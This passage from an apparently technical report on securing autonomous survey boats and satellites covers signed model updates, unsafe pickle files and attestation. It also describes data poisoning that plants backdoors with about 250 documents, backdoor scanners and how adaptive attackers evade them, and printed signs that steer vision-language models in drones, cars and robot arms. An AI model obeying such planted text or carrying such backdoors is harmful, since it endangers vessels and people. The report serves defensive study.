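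Larger models can be impractical to send over a slow link. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) describes a model of about 20 MB prepared for the radar satellite Chaohu-1, plus less than 1 MB of programs to run it. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) describes SateLight, which sends only the changed parts of an application and rebuilds the whole on the satellite. Across ten applications, it cut transmission time by 57% on average and rebuilt every one correctly. Its developers also used it for a live update on the satellite BUPT-2. Even so, at 9.6 kbit/s and 28 minutes of contact a day, a 1 GB model would take about 500 days to send, and a patch a tenth of that size would take seven weeks.

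The European Space Agency (ESA) has let outsiders supply models. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (2022) describes a competition to build models that could run on ESA's OPS-SAT satellite. *Continuous Monitoring for Road Flooding With Satellite Onboard Computing For Navigation* (Vatsal, Nandi and Manilal, 2024) presents a small model for detecting flooded roads, designed for a similar challenge on ESA's Φsat-2. An operator who signs an outside team's model is vouching for training done on someone else's computers.

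### A patch for the boats' model

The full model takes about 52 minutes to send, but a patch 1% as large takes 31 seconds. Ordinary retraining adjusts nearly every weight a little, so the company gets a patch this small only if it decides before retraining to keep most of the weights fixed.

The boat builds the new model from the patch and the old model, so a patch with a valid signature can still produce the wrong result. Boat 17 may have missed the previous update, or a failing memory chip or an intruder may have changed some of the old weights. The manifest should therefore list hashes for the old model that the patch fits, the patch itself, and the complete new model. The boat checks the old model before applying the patch and checks the rebuilt file before loading it. If the rebuilt file is wrong, the boat keeps the old model and requests the full 100 MB file.

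Even a small patch can greatly change the boat's behaviour. One per cent of the model is 250,000 numbers, which may well be enough for a backdoor, so the company should repeat all its tests on the rebuilt model.

The company should also test the exact version that the boat will run. Engineers often convert a model for the machine's computer, for example by rounding its numbers to make it run faster. An internet draft by Sharif, one person's proposal rather than a standard, cites research in which attackers inserted hostile weights into rounded models with 88.7% success, while the models passed the standard security checks. This second-hand figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but converting the model before testing and signing it takes almost no extra work.

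### Model files that can run code

Many developers save models with Python's pickle module. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that a pickle file is itself a small program that rebuilds the saved object. Whoever writes the file can add other instructions, which run as soon as someone opens it. On a boat, they would run with all the permissions of the program that loads the model, before the model examined any images.

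Pickle remains popular even though safer formats exist. *PickleFuzzer* cites a study of Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, in which monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025) adds that developers who convert a model to a safer format often leave the pickle file in place for older software, so a company can download the dangerous version by mistake.

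Hugging Face scans these files for malicious instructions. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,125 files that might have used pickle, all from popular recent repositories. The site's scanner had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 did use pickle but had no valid scan result. A "caution" label on about a third of the scanned files doesn't help an operator much. A "safe" label isn't a guarantee either, because *PickleBall* built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

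A better option is a loader that can't run instructions at all. The SafeTensors format holds only arrays of numbers and a short description of their names and shapes. If a company has to open a pickle file, it can use a restricted loader, which refuses any instruction outside a short approved list. *PickleBall* also takes this approach, which *Beyond F1* (2026) contrasts with scanners that only detect problems. The survey company could convert outside models to SafeTensors on an isolated computer on land and have the boats reject files in any other format.

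Even the parser for a numbers-only format may have flaws, for example if it accepts a false size in the description without checking it. Many models also come with ordinary programs that prepare the images, and the company has to review those like any other code. A harmless file format also doesn't limit what the numbers in the file can make the boat do.

### Signing models and recording their training data

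Until recently, model developers had no common way to sign their models. In June 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented one from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The specification's signed manifest lists a hash for every file in the model, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*.

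Checking every file matters because the weights are only part of a model. If an attacker swapped two names in the boats' list of labels, a boat could report rocks as open water even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

According to OpenSSF, the signing tool accepts models of any format or size and works with several kinds of keys. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its public catalogue this way since March 2025. A boat should check the model's files every time it loads them, as secure boot does for programs. A model update still needs the version counter and expiry dates of an ordinary update.

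A signature also can't show whether a model was trained soundly. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) says that nobody can simply inspect a model's weights for malware. That is mostly right, although some methods can now detect certain backdoors from the weights.

Developers can respond by signing records of the training as well. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition for AI security, sets out steps towards tamper-proof records of how developers made a model. Google (2025) expects such records to automate much of the work after a break-in. Suppose a supplier of sea images discovers that somebody tampered with its March collection. With good records, the survey company can find out within minutes which of its models used those images and which boats run those models. The records don't show that the images were clean to begin with, so a signed list of 50,000 images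 could still include 250 hostile ones.

### How few poisoned examples are enough

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can plant a backdoor without access to the company's computers. Many people assumed that this would get harder as models grew, because the clean data would dilute the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (essentially weights) each.

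The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. With 100, the attack failed. For the largest models, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

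The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team gave a finished model extra training (fine-tuning). Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

A backdoor that makes a machine carry out a particular action may need more poisoned examples than one that makes a model produce gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that commercial models usually receive. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

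The boats' model also recognises images, not text, so the company can't treat 250 as a safety threshold. It would still be sensible for the company to ask how many images an outsider could add to its training data, rather than what percentage they would make up. If it uses a public collection that anyone can contribute to, the number could easily be several hundred.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

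Suppose the new model finds every obstacle in 3,000 test images. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

At a rate of 0.1%, a boat that examines one image a second could miss something in about 86 of the 86,400 images it examines each day. Most of those misses would be harmless because the next image usually shows the same obstacle. But the company also needs to test whole voyages and count how often the boat fails to avoid something.

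The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what the boats will meet at sea. Three thousand images from one sunny afternoon don't meet these conditions. The designer of a backdoor deliberately breaks the assumption. Suppose the model ignores any vessel with a certain pattern of coloured squares on its hull. However many images are tested, if none contains the pattern, the model can pass every test and still fail whenever an attacker displays it.

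Behavioural tests are still worth running, since an ordinary training mistake is far more likely than a backdoor. They should use the same hardware as the machine in the field. Chaohu-1's operators test on a copy of the satellite's computer before they upload anything, and *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes experiments on a ground copy of a computer attached to the International Space Station. The survey company could also run the new model on a few boats for a week without giving it control, and examine every image for which its output differs from the old model's.

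### Searching a model for a backdoor

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to work on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has others to compare them with, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as models grew.

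A detector that worked on images often failed on language. The programme also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger.

The boats' model is small and works on images, so weight analysis may suit it if the company can obtain or train enough clean models to compare it with. But the newest experiments are mostly on language models, and they show that much depends on what the defender already has.

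Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), needs only the suspect model. The paper found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. The scanner gets the model to repeat such examples, picks out recurring phrases, and tests which of them sharply change the model's behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters, and their most successful method tried thousands of possible triggers one at a time.

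A clean model for comparison makes other methods possible. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the clean model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, and any prompt on which the two models still differ strongly is worth examining. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) start from the public model that the suspect came from and translate the changes in its weights into words. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) also examines the weights, but looks for the trigger itself.

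| Study | Best result | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output | Looks for a fixed phrase that the model has memorised |
| Hughes and colleagues | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | The list of candidates already contained the trigger |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Ranked prompts near the trigger well above chance | The test prompts must include something close to the trigger |
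| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Put a word that names the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | Needs the original model, and a scorer who knows the word |
| Khilar | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Found it in 0 of 16 once the attacker adapted |

The results aren't directly comparable, because each team used its own backdoors, and some results make the method look better than it is. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the same calculation as for the 3,000 images, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. When Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in a model they had backdoored themselves, they found only weak signs of them. They also added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers to their test set by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain something similar.

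Attackers who know the defence are the bigger problem. Khilar's attacker defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one disguise hides a backdoor from methods that compare the models' behaviour, and another from methods that compare their weights. No single method resisted both disguises. Triggers without fixed wording are also hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues found triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, in tests with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

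If a scan finds a backdoor, that is a good reason to reject the model, but a clean result is weak evidence that the model has none. For now, the survey company probably gains more from controlling where its model comes from. It can start from a public model with a known publisher, use images that it collected or checked, and train on its own computers. Comparing the trained model with the public one would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the public model, because both would contain it. If the company does find a backdoor, it should train a replacement from a trusted source. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, so a repaired model might still be dangerous.

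### Models that learn in the field

Some machines can train a model themselves. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports training a model on board a spacecraft to interpret thermal images and help control the craft's orientation. *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (2023) proposes on-board training as an alternative to sending new weights from the ground.

The machine needs correct answers to learn from, and these may come from outside. *Fast model inference* suggests that a satellite with better instruments could supply them. For the small satellite SpIRIT, *Mitigating Challenges of the Space Environment for Onboard Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a ground system that uses other satellites' data to estimate whether an image contains clouds. The ground system then sends this estimate to SpIRIT as a label for refining the model on board.

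Such labels need the same protection as commands. An attacker who could forge them might teach the satellite to mistake clouds for clear sky without sending it a model. Authentication tags would keep out forged labels but not wrong ones from a genuine source. An attacker could also tamper with what a machine's sensors observe. If the survey boats learned from experience, someone could repeatedly float harmless objects with odd markings across their route until the boats learned to ignore anything with those markings.

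Training on each boat would also ruin one of the company's best checks, which is comparing the hash of each boat's model with that of the official release. While all 200 boats run the same signed model, a different hash reveals tampering. If each boat trained its own model, the company would receive 200 different hashes, none of which it could match to an official release.

The company can avoid this by training on land. A boat can send home 1,000 images of 50 kB each in about 26 minutes. Staff then check the labels, train and test one model, sign it, and send every boat the same patch. A spacecraft with too little contact for this may have to learn on board. It should keep the original signed model, let training change only a small part of a copy, and test the result on a fixed set of signed images before using it. This test could miss a backdoor because the images won't contain the attacker's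 trigger. The craft should therefore also return to the signed model after a set time unless its operator approves the new one.

### Signs and messages that a machine may obey

The boats' obstacle model only marks obstacles in an image, so it can't follow written orders. Some newer drones and robots use vision-language models, which take in images and text together and describe the next action in words. The words on any sign in the camera's view enter the same model as the operator's orders, so an attacker may be able to steer the machine with a printed sign.

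Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested misleading signs on simulated drones and cars and on a small real vehicle. They assumed an attacker who knew the machine's standing instructions and could try out signs on the same model beforehand. In the test with the real vehicle, another vehicle blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose to drive on in about 4% of cases without a sign and in 88% with a printed sign on the other vehicle. For InternVL, a smaller model with public weights, the figure rose from 17% to 54%. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned a possible collision and then gave the sign as the reason to proceed.

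In a simulated emergency landing, the drone always chose a clear roof over a cluttered one. After the researchers put a sign on the cluttered roof, the drone headed there in 92% of runs.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found lower success rates for robot arms that sort objects. In 5,670 trials, signs succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. One likely reason for the lower rates is that Burbano and colleagues used a computer search to find the most effective wording and colours, while the sorting trials used a fixed set of 20 texts. All of these models are more than a year old, so neither study shows how well the newest ones resist such signs.

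The sorting study also tried three defences: a warning in the model's instructions, a second verification step, and masking any text in the image. They reduced the risk substantially, but each had drawbacks. Masking is the most thorough, but it also hides genuine warnings. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes an unprotected driving model that followed a billboard's instruction to turn right, but drove on despite a real sign that the road was closed. When the researchers added a step that judges whether text is relevant and fits the rest of the scene, the system handled both cases correctly. However, these are selected examples, and if the added step relies on a model, well-chosen text might mislead that model too.

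A more dependable defence is to separate data from orders before anything reaches the model. Orders from the control room carry authentication tags, so an ordinary program can verify them and record the boat's task where the model can't change it. Everything else, including signs, radio messages and the names of nearby ships, is only information about the surroundings.

Some of that information can be sent as numbers instead of text. If the survey company added a language model to plan routes, an ordinary program could pass it each ship's position, speed and heading from the AIS broadcasts and leave out the ship's name and destination. Anyone with a transmitter can write whatever they like in those two text fields, so leaving them out keeps any instructions written there from reaching the model.

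Other text, such as a notice that a harbour entrance is closed, has to reach the model. The company can label the notice as data, but the model processes the label, the notice and the genuine orders as one input, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the notice as data. The company should therefore expect hostile text to manipulate the model occasionally, and have a separate program decide which of the model's proposed actions the boat may carry out.

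## Limiting damage and recovering machines out of reach

Every check described so far can fail. Someone may tamper with version 34 of the control program before the company signs it, or a backdoored model may pass all its tests. The survey company should therefore assume that malicious code will one day run on a boat. It should design the boats so that the code can't easily reach the rudder, and so that people on land can remove it.

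Repair from land matters because visiting each boat by ship is so slow. Sending the control program and the obstacle model over a boat's link takes 73 minutes. A ship that visited two boats a day would need 100 days to reach all 200.

### Keeping the modem away from the rudder

The modem handles outside data all day, so malicious code may well start there. The modem should have only one connection to the control computer, with a filter that passes only expected kinds of message. The boats' orders are easy to filter. Suppose there are 12 kinds of order, each with a fixed length, and every number has an allowed range, such as 0 to 359 for a heading in degrees. The filter drops any message that doesn't fit these rules before a larger program has to interpret it.

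DARPA's *HACMS*, the US military research agency's account of a programme to secure unmanned vehicles, attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers. A filter is also a parser, so its code should be short enough to check thoroughly. It should also run on a chip whose firmware the modem can't change, since the Jeep's separating chip failed because it lacked that protection.

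Filters are much less effective on files. A range check can't tell a good 40 MB program from a bad one, so the filter can only make sure the file goes to the update installer, which has to rely on signatures.

Inside the control computer, each program should have only the rights that its job requires. For the boats, the rights might look like this:

| Program | May read | May change |
|---|---|---|
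| Obstacle recognition | Camera images, radar | Its own list of obstacles |
| Route planner | Obstacle list, position, verified orders | Proposed course and speed |
| Steering | Proposed course and speed | Rudder and throttle |
| Update installer | Files from the filter | Spare software slot |
| Log sender | Other programs' records | Outgoing reports |

Malicious code in the log sender could send false reports to land, but it couldn't steer. In the obstacle program it could do more harm, because restricting a program's rights doesn't ensure that its output is correct. The code could leave a ship off the list of obstacles, and the route planner would then plot a course straight through it.

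### Limits on speed, area and thrust

A small, separate computer between the control computer and the motors can catch some of what other defences miss. It enforces a few fixed limits, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. It could be the same safety computer that accepts new software only by cable in harbour.

A speed limit is the simplest way to limit damage. A boat at 6 knots hits with a quarter of the energy of the same boat at 12 knots. But a boat sometimes needs full power to get out of a ship's way, so a constant 6-knot limit could cause a collision. The limiter could instead allow 12 knots for two minutes in any hour, enough to cover about 740 metres.

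An area limiter keeps the boat inside its survey zone. It needs its own GPS receiver, because malicious code on the control computer could send it a false position. False GPS signals would still give both receivers a wrong position, so the limiter could also compare the GPS track with the boat's speed and compass heading, and cut the throttle if they differ widely for several minutes.

For a satellite, the equivalent is a limit on thrust. In a 500 km orbit, slowing a satellite by 1 metre per second lowers the lowest point of its orbit by about 3.6 km. If a limiter allowed only that much each day, malicious code would need about eight weeks to bring the lowest point down to 300 km, and the operator would probably notice within days. Avoiding debris generally takes much less than 1 metre per second, so the limit would rarely interfere.

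Some operators can't accept such limits. In their work in DARPA's programme, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order a military drone to do anything, even crash (*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, 2018). They concluded that if an attacker takes over such a user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". That conclusion follows from their assumption. But a survey company has no reason ever to send a boat through a harbour at full speed, so it can forbid this for everyone, including its own control room.

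### The helicopter trials

The best evidence that isolation works on a real machine comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It started with a hobby quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers and gave them the design documents and source code.

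The red team broke into both original aircraft easily. Cofer and colleagues report that the team compromised the quadcopter in several ways, including through its unencrypted radio link, and the helicopter in less than an hour. The helicopter's weaknesses were configuration and memory errors in software from outside suppliers. According to DARPA, the team then reached the flight-control computer and controlled the whole system.

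The engineers then rebuilt much of the software. Each aircraft had two computers. The flight computer kept it stable, while the mission computer communicated with the ground, ran the camera and directed the flight computer. They installed seL4 on the mission computer. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, and decides what memory and devices each program can use. Fisher describes in *Formal Methods at Scale* how seL4 divided the mission computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the flight computer. The other held the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux.

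They also rewrote critical programs in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and added checks on who had sent a command. This was a large job because the original mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work for the helicopter.

The red team had six weeks to break into the new version and failed. DARPA then let the team run its own code in the camera partition, but it couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt anything beyond it. In a later test, the team tried again while the helicopter was in the air with two pilots aboard.

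Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks in the flight tests. In one, a tampered maintenance device in the helicopter's USB port injected a virus meant to spread and disable the camera. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that the helicopter used this port to store flight data, although US military systems usually restrict USB. In the other, hostile camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Cofer and colleagues say that the final software stopped both attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) says that the attack compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight. The two accounts are consistent if those subsystems were where the attackers started.

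Starting with the camera mattered because it could affect where the helicopter flew. It could lock on to a spot on the ground and work out the coordinates, and the helicopter would then circle that spot. Darren Cofer told Aviation Today that in this mode "the aircraft is being guided by the camera itself". A partition stops hostile camera software from writing to the flight controls, but if the mission relies on the camera's coordinates, false ones can still send the helicopter to the wrong place. The boats' obstacle list has the same weakness, which is another reason to have a limiter.

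DARPA writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition and that nobody has hacked the system since. The red team was more careful in its own report, calling the final vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack". It found no isolation failures in the software that the engineers had verified, which was most, but not all, of the helicopter's software. The flight computer, for example, ran an unverified commercial operating system. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

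The trials also combined several changes, so they don't show how much each one contributed. Since the foothold test mainly stressed the partitions, a company that can afford only one of these changes should probably start with partitions.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Testing can't show that a kernel is free of faults, so the makers of the seL4 kernel wrote mathematical proofs about its code, and a computer checks every step. According to the project's page about the proofs, the code does exactly what its specification states, and on some processors the proof extends to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The page also describes proofs that one program can't change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its secrets unless the system's designer has allowed it.

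Since the main proof of seL4 in 2009, nobody has found a case in which its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code failed to meet the specification. Over the same period, engineers found defects in versions that the proofs don't cover, such as those that use several processor cores, and small defects in the unverified parts of verified versions.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those parts. They include about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, they no longer apply, which matters more in orbit than at sea. The proof about secrets doesn't cover timing channels, in which a program leaks information through how long it takes to do something.

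For the survey boats, the most important assumption is about devices that read and write memory directly, without going through the processor. Network cards and camera interfaces often do this to save time. A hostile device of this kind, or one with a faulty driver, could overwrite the kernel. The company can connect the modem through a simple serial port instead of a card inside the control computer. Alternatively, it can use a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but it would then have to trust that unit and its settings.

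The proofs also don't show that the designer configured the system safely. If an engineer gives the camera partition permission to write to the steering program's memory, seL4 will allow it to do so. The proofs don't show that the steering program works correctly either. A buyer who hears that a machine "runs seL4" should ask which version it runs, on which processor, and which programs share a partition. A company that switches on a second processor core to speed up its obstacle model may no longer be running the verified version, without realizing it.

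### Proofs written by AI

Proofs of this kind used to be too expensive for almost everyone. The one for seL4 took about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which contain code that other programs reuse. Anthropic and another company, Theorem, did the work in a few weeks.

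The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any crash it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the team turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them. Rocq would reject a proof that contained a mistake, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning.

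The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 33 lines per instruction, or some 600,000 in total, which is more than anyone would write by hand. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzz testing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used parser.

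These results are most useful for the code that interprets messages from outside, where one memory error can let an attacker run code without a key. But the proofs cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. A boat with a different processor would need new proofs. The boats' 40 MB control program would fit within the size limit, but their 100 MB model file would not.

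A program proven never to crash can still give wrong answers, such as a parser that reads every speed of 4 knots as 12. Claude also did something closer to the seL4 work, proving that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. For the survey company, the sensible first use of this method would be on the filter between the modem and the control computer, because the filter is short and exposed to attackers, and the company can write down exactly what it should accept.

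### A hostile part inside a satellite

Most small satellites lack the partitions that protected the helicopter. In *SpyChain*, Vanlyssel and colleagues tested what a hostile part could do in NASA's simulator for small satellites. The simulator runs the agency's core Flight System, whose programs exchange messages over a shared software bus. Any program can read any message, and it can also send one under another program's name because the bus doesn't check the sender.

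The researchers took the role of a supplier's employee and built five versions of malicious code hidden in the software that comes with an ordinary part. In the simplest, one program waited for a timer to run out and then secretly sent the satellite's status data to the attacker's ground station. Another waited until navigation signals showed that the satellite was in orbit. The other three divided the work between two programs so that neither looked suspicious alone. All five passed integration and testing because the code did only its official job until after launch. It could later crash the flight software and make the crash look like an ordinary bug.

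The researchers considered only the fifth version fully hidden, because its two programs communicated by a route the ground station couldn't monitor. Thorough analysis before launch might have caught the single-program versions, and an alert operator might have noticed the messages in the other two versions.

*SpyChain* also proposes defences, but its experiments give little evidence of how well they would work. The team put a limit on how many messages a program may send inside the malicious program itself, where a real attacker would leave it out. Similarly, a single program, rather than the bus, checked messages against a list of permitted ones. An attempt to restrict what each program could ask of the operating system ran into compatibility problems. These designs are reasonable, and HACMS suggests that the general approach works, but they will be effective only if the bus or the kernel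 enforces them.

The attack is also limited as evidence because the simulator always sent data to one ground station, which the researchers treated as the attacker's, and didn't reproduce radiation or weak signals. However, NASA told the team that missions using this software currently lack such defences and depend mainly on trustworthy parts and checks before launch.

*Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) describes a later simulation in which a hostile program imitated a star tracker, a camera that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars. The program sent false readings in the right format and at the right intervals, and the ground station accepted them. It could mix them with the genuine readings, or switch off the real star tracker and take its place. An operator who believed the false readings might send a command for a harmful manoeuvre with valid authentication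 tags.

The researchers suggest authenticating the data inside the satellite. If the star tracker had its own key, another part couldn't imitate it. But a tampered star tracker would attach a valid authentication tag to false readings, so the satellite also needs to compare sensors. Many small satellites also have sun sensors and magnetic sensors, which are less precise but would expose a large error. The survey boats can compare sonar depths with a chart in the same way.

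### Releasing an update in stages

Separation limits what one infected program can do to a boat, but the company also needs to limit how many boats a bad update reaches, so it releases updates in stages. It sends version 34 to a few boats, watches them, and sends it to more only if those boats operate normally.

If a fault shows up in a fraction *q* of boats, the chance that a trial on *n* boats reveals it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

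| Share of boats in which the fault shows | Trial on 2 boats | Trial on 20 boats | Trial on 60 boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| 10% | 19% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 75% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A trial on two boats would catch a gross error but would miss a fault that disables 10% of boats about four times out of five. A trial on 20 boats would catch that fault 88% of the time and lose about two boats to it on average. Without a trial, the fault would disable about 20 boats.

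The formula assumes that the trial boats are typical of the fleet. If all 20 have the new sonar and the fault affects only the old one, the trial will not reveal the fault. The company should choose boats that have different equipment and work in different waters.

The worst accidental example occurred on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't run long enough to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The modems that AcidRain wiped similarly could no longer connect to download a repair.

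The CrowdStrike file contained settings for the program, not a new version of it. CrowdStrike released new versions in stages but sent this kind of file to everyone at once, after a faulty automatic check. The file crashed nearly every Windows computer that received it and had the relevant version of the program, so a trial on even a handful would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The survey company should therefore stage its 20 kB settings files as carefully as its 40 MB programs.

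A small trial can also miss a fault if it is too short. In October 2025 an over-the-air update caused some Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids to lose power. The cars started normally afterwards, and several owners reported that they lost power while driving. Jeep withdrew the update and sent out a fix. The faulty version could easily have passed a test at start-up, like the boats' hour-long check of version 34.

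Suppose a fault appears about once in 1,000 hours of running. Watching two boats for three days gives 144 hours and about a 13% chance of seeing the fault. Watching 20 boats for a week gives 3,360 hours and about a 97% chance. The company might run both trials in turn before it updates the remaining 178 boats.

None of this helps against code that waits for a date. Code set to act on 1 March will pass a trial that ends in January, whether the trial covers 2 boats, 20 or the whole fleet. The company can keep a test boat in harbour with its own time server and its clock set several months ahead. This would expose the simplest versions, but not code that waits for a particular place or an outside signal, like the *SpyChain* programs that waited for orbit.

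Another precaution is to keep 20 boats one version behind for a few months, so that some boats still work if the newer version fails on all the others on the same day. Those 20 would lack the latest security fixes, so the delay seems worthwhile when an update only adds features, but not when it closes a flaw that attackers already use.

### Noticing malicious code on board

Malicious code that has passed every test may still behave differently from the program it replaced. It may send more data than usual, contact a new address, or request permissions the old program never needed. A monitor on the boat can look for such changes if it runs in its own partition, where the code it monitors can't switch it off.

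False alarms are the main difficulty. If each of the 200 boats checks itself once an hour, the fleet makes 4,800 checks a day. A monitor that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks would raise about five a day, or some 1,750 a year. If the fleet has one real infection in that year, staff will have learned to ignore the alarm by the time it happens.

The boat's automatic response to a single alarm should therefore be limited to mild steps, such as saving its logs, lowering its speed limit and requesting a fuller check. A person can order anything more drastic. Keeping the automatic response mild also makes it harder for an attacker to stop the fleet by provoking alarms.

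The logs need protection too. According to *SpyChain*, small satellites rarely record which files or radio functions their programs use, and often lose those records when they restart. On a boat, the monitor could add each record to a store that other programs can't erase, and send a short summary to shore every day.

### Proving what software a boat is running

A boat can report the hash of its software, but malicious code in the reporting program can simply send the correct one. Remote attestation makes this much harder by giving the job to a separate security chip. The chip holds a value *r*, which it sets to zero only when the boat restarts. Before each program starts, the one before it computes the new program's hash *h* and sends it to the chip, which calculates

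*r* ← H(*r*, *h*),

where H is a hash function. The control program can add to this record but can't undo it. If a tampered program has started, its hash is already part of *r*, and nobody knows a practical way to choose later entries that would bring *r* back to the expected value.

To check boat 17, the company sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with *r*, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the boat from replaying an old answer. Because each chip has its own key, an infected boat also cannot pass off an uninfected boat's answer as its own. The company then compares *r* with the value for the official release.

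As with secure boot, the first program in the chain must be stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Attestation also covers only the software the boat started with. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the route planner an hour later and runs code in working memory, *r* stays the same. If the official release contains malicious code, attestation will confirm that the boat is running that release but won't detect the malicious code.

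*Silent Subversion* recommends attestation for each part of a satellite but notes that small satellites have little power or processing capacity to spare. Checking their parts at startup and after anything unusual may be enough.

### Why ordinary recovery fails against an attacker

Engineers have long built machines that recover by themselves from faults caused by frozen programs, failed updates and radiation, but they did not design for an attacker who tries to block the recovery. Planta and colleagues argue that this makes a hacked satellite part almost impossible to reset. The table shows how an attacker could block recovery on a boat, and what might prevent it.

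| Recovery tool | The fault it was built for | What malicious code could do | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer that restarts a silent computer | Frozen program | Keep answering the timer | Timer that needs a signed message from land |
| Spare software slot | Failed update | Overwrite both slots | Recovery copy that the control computer can't change |
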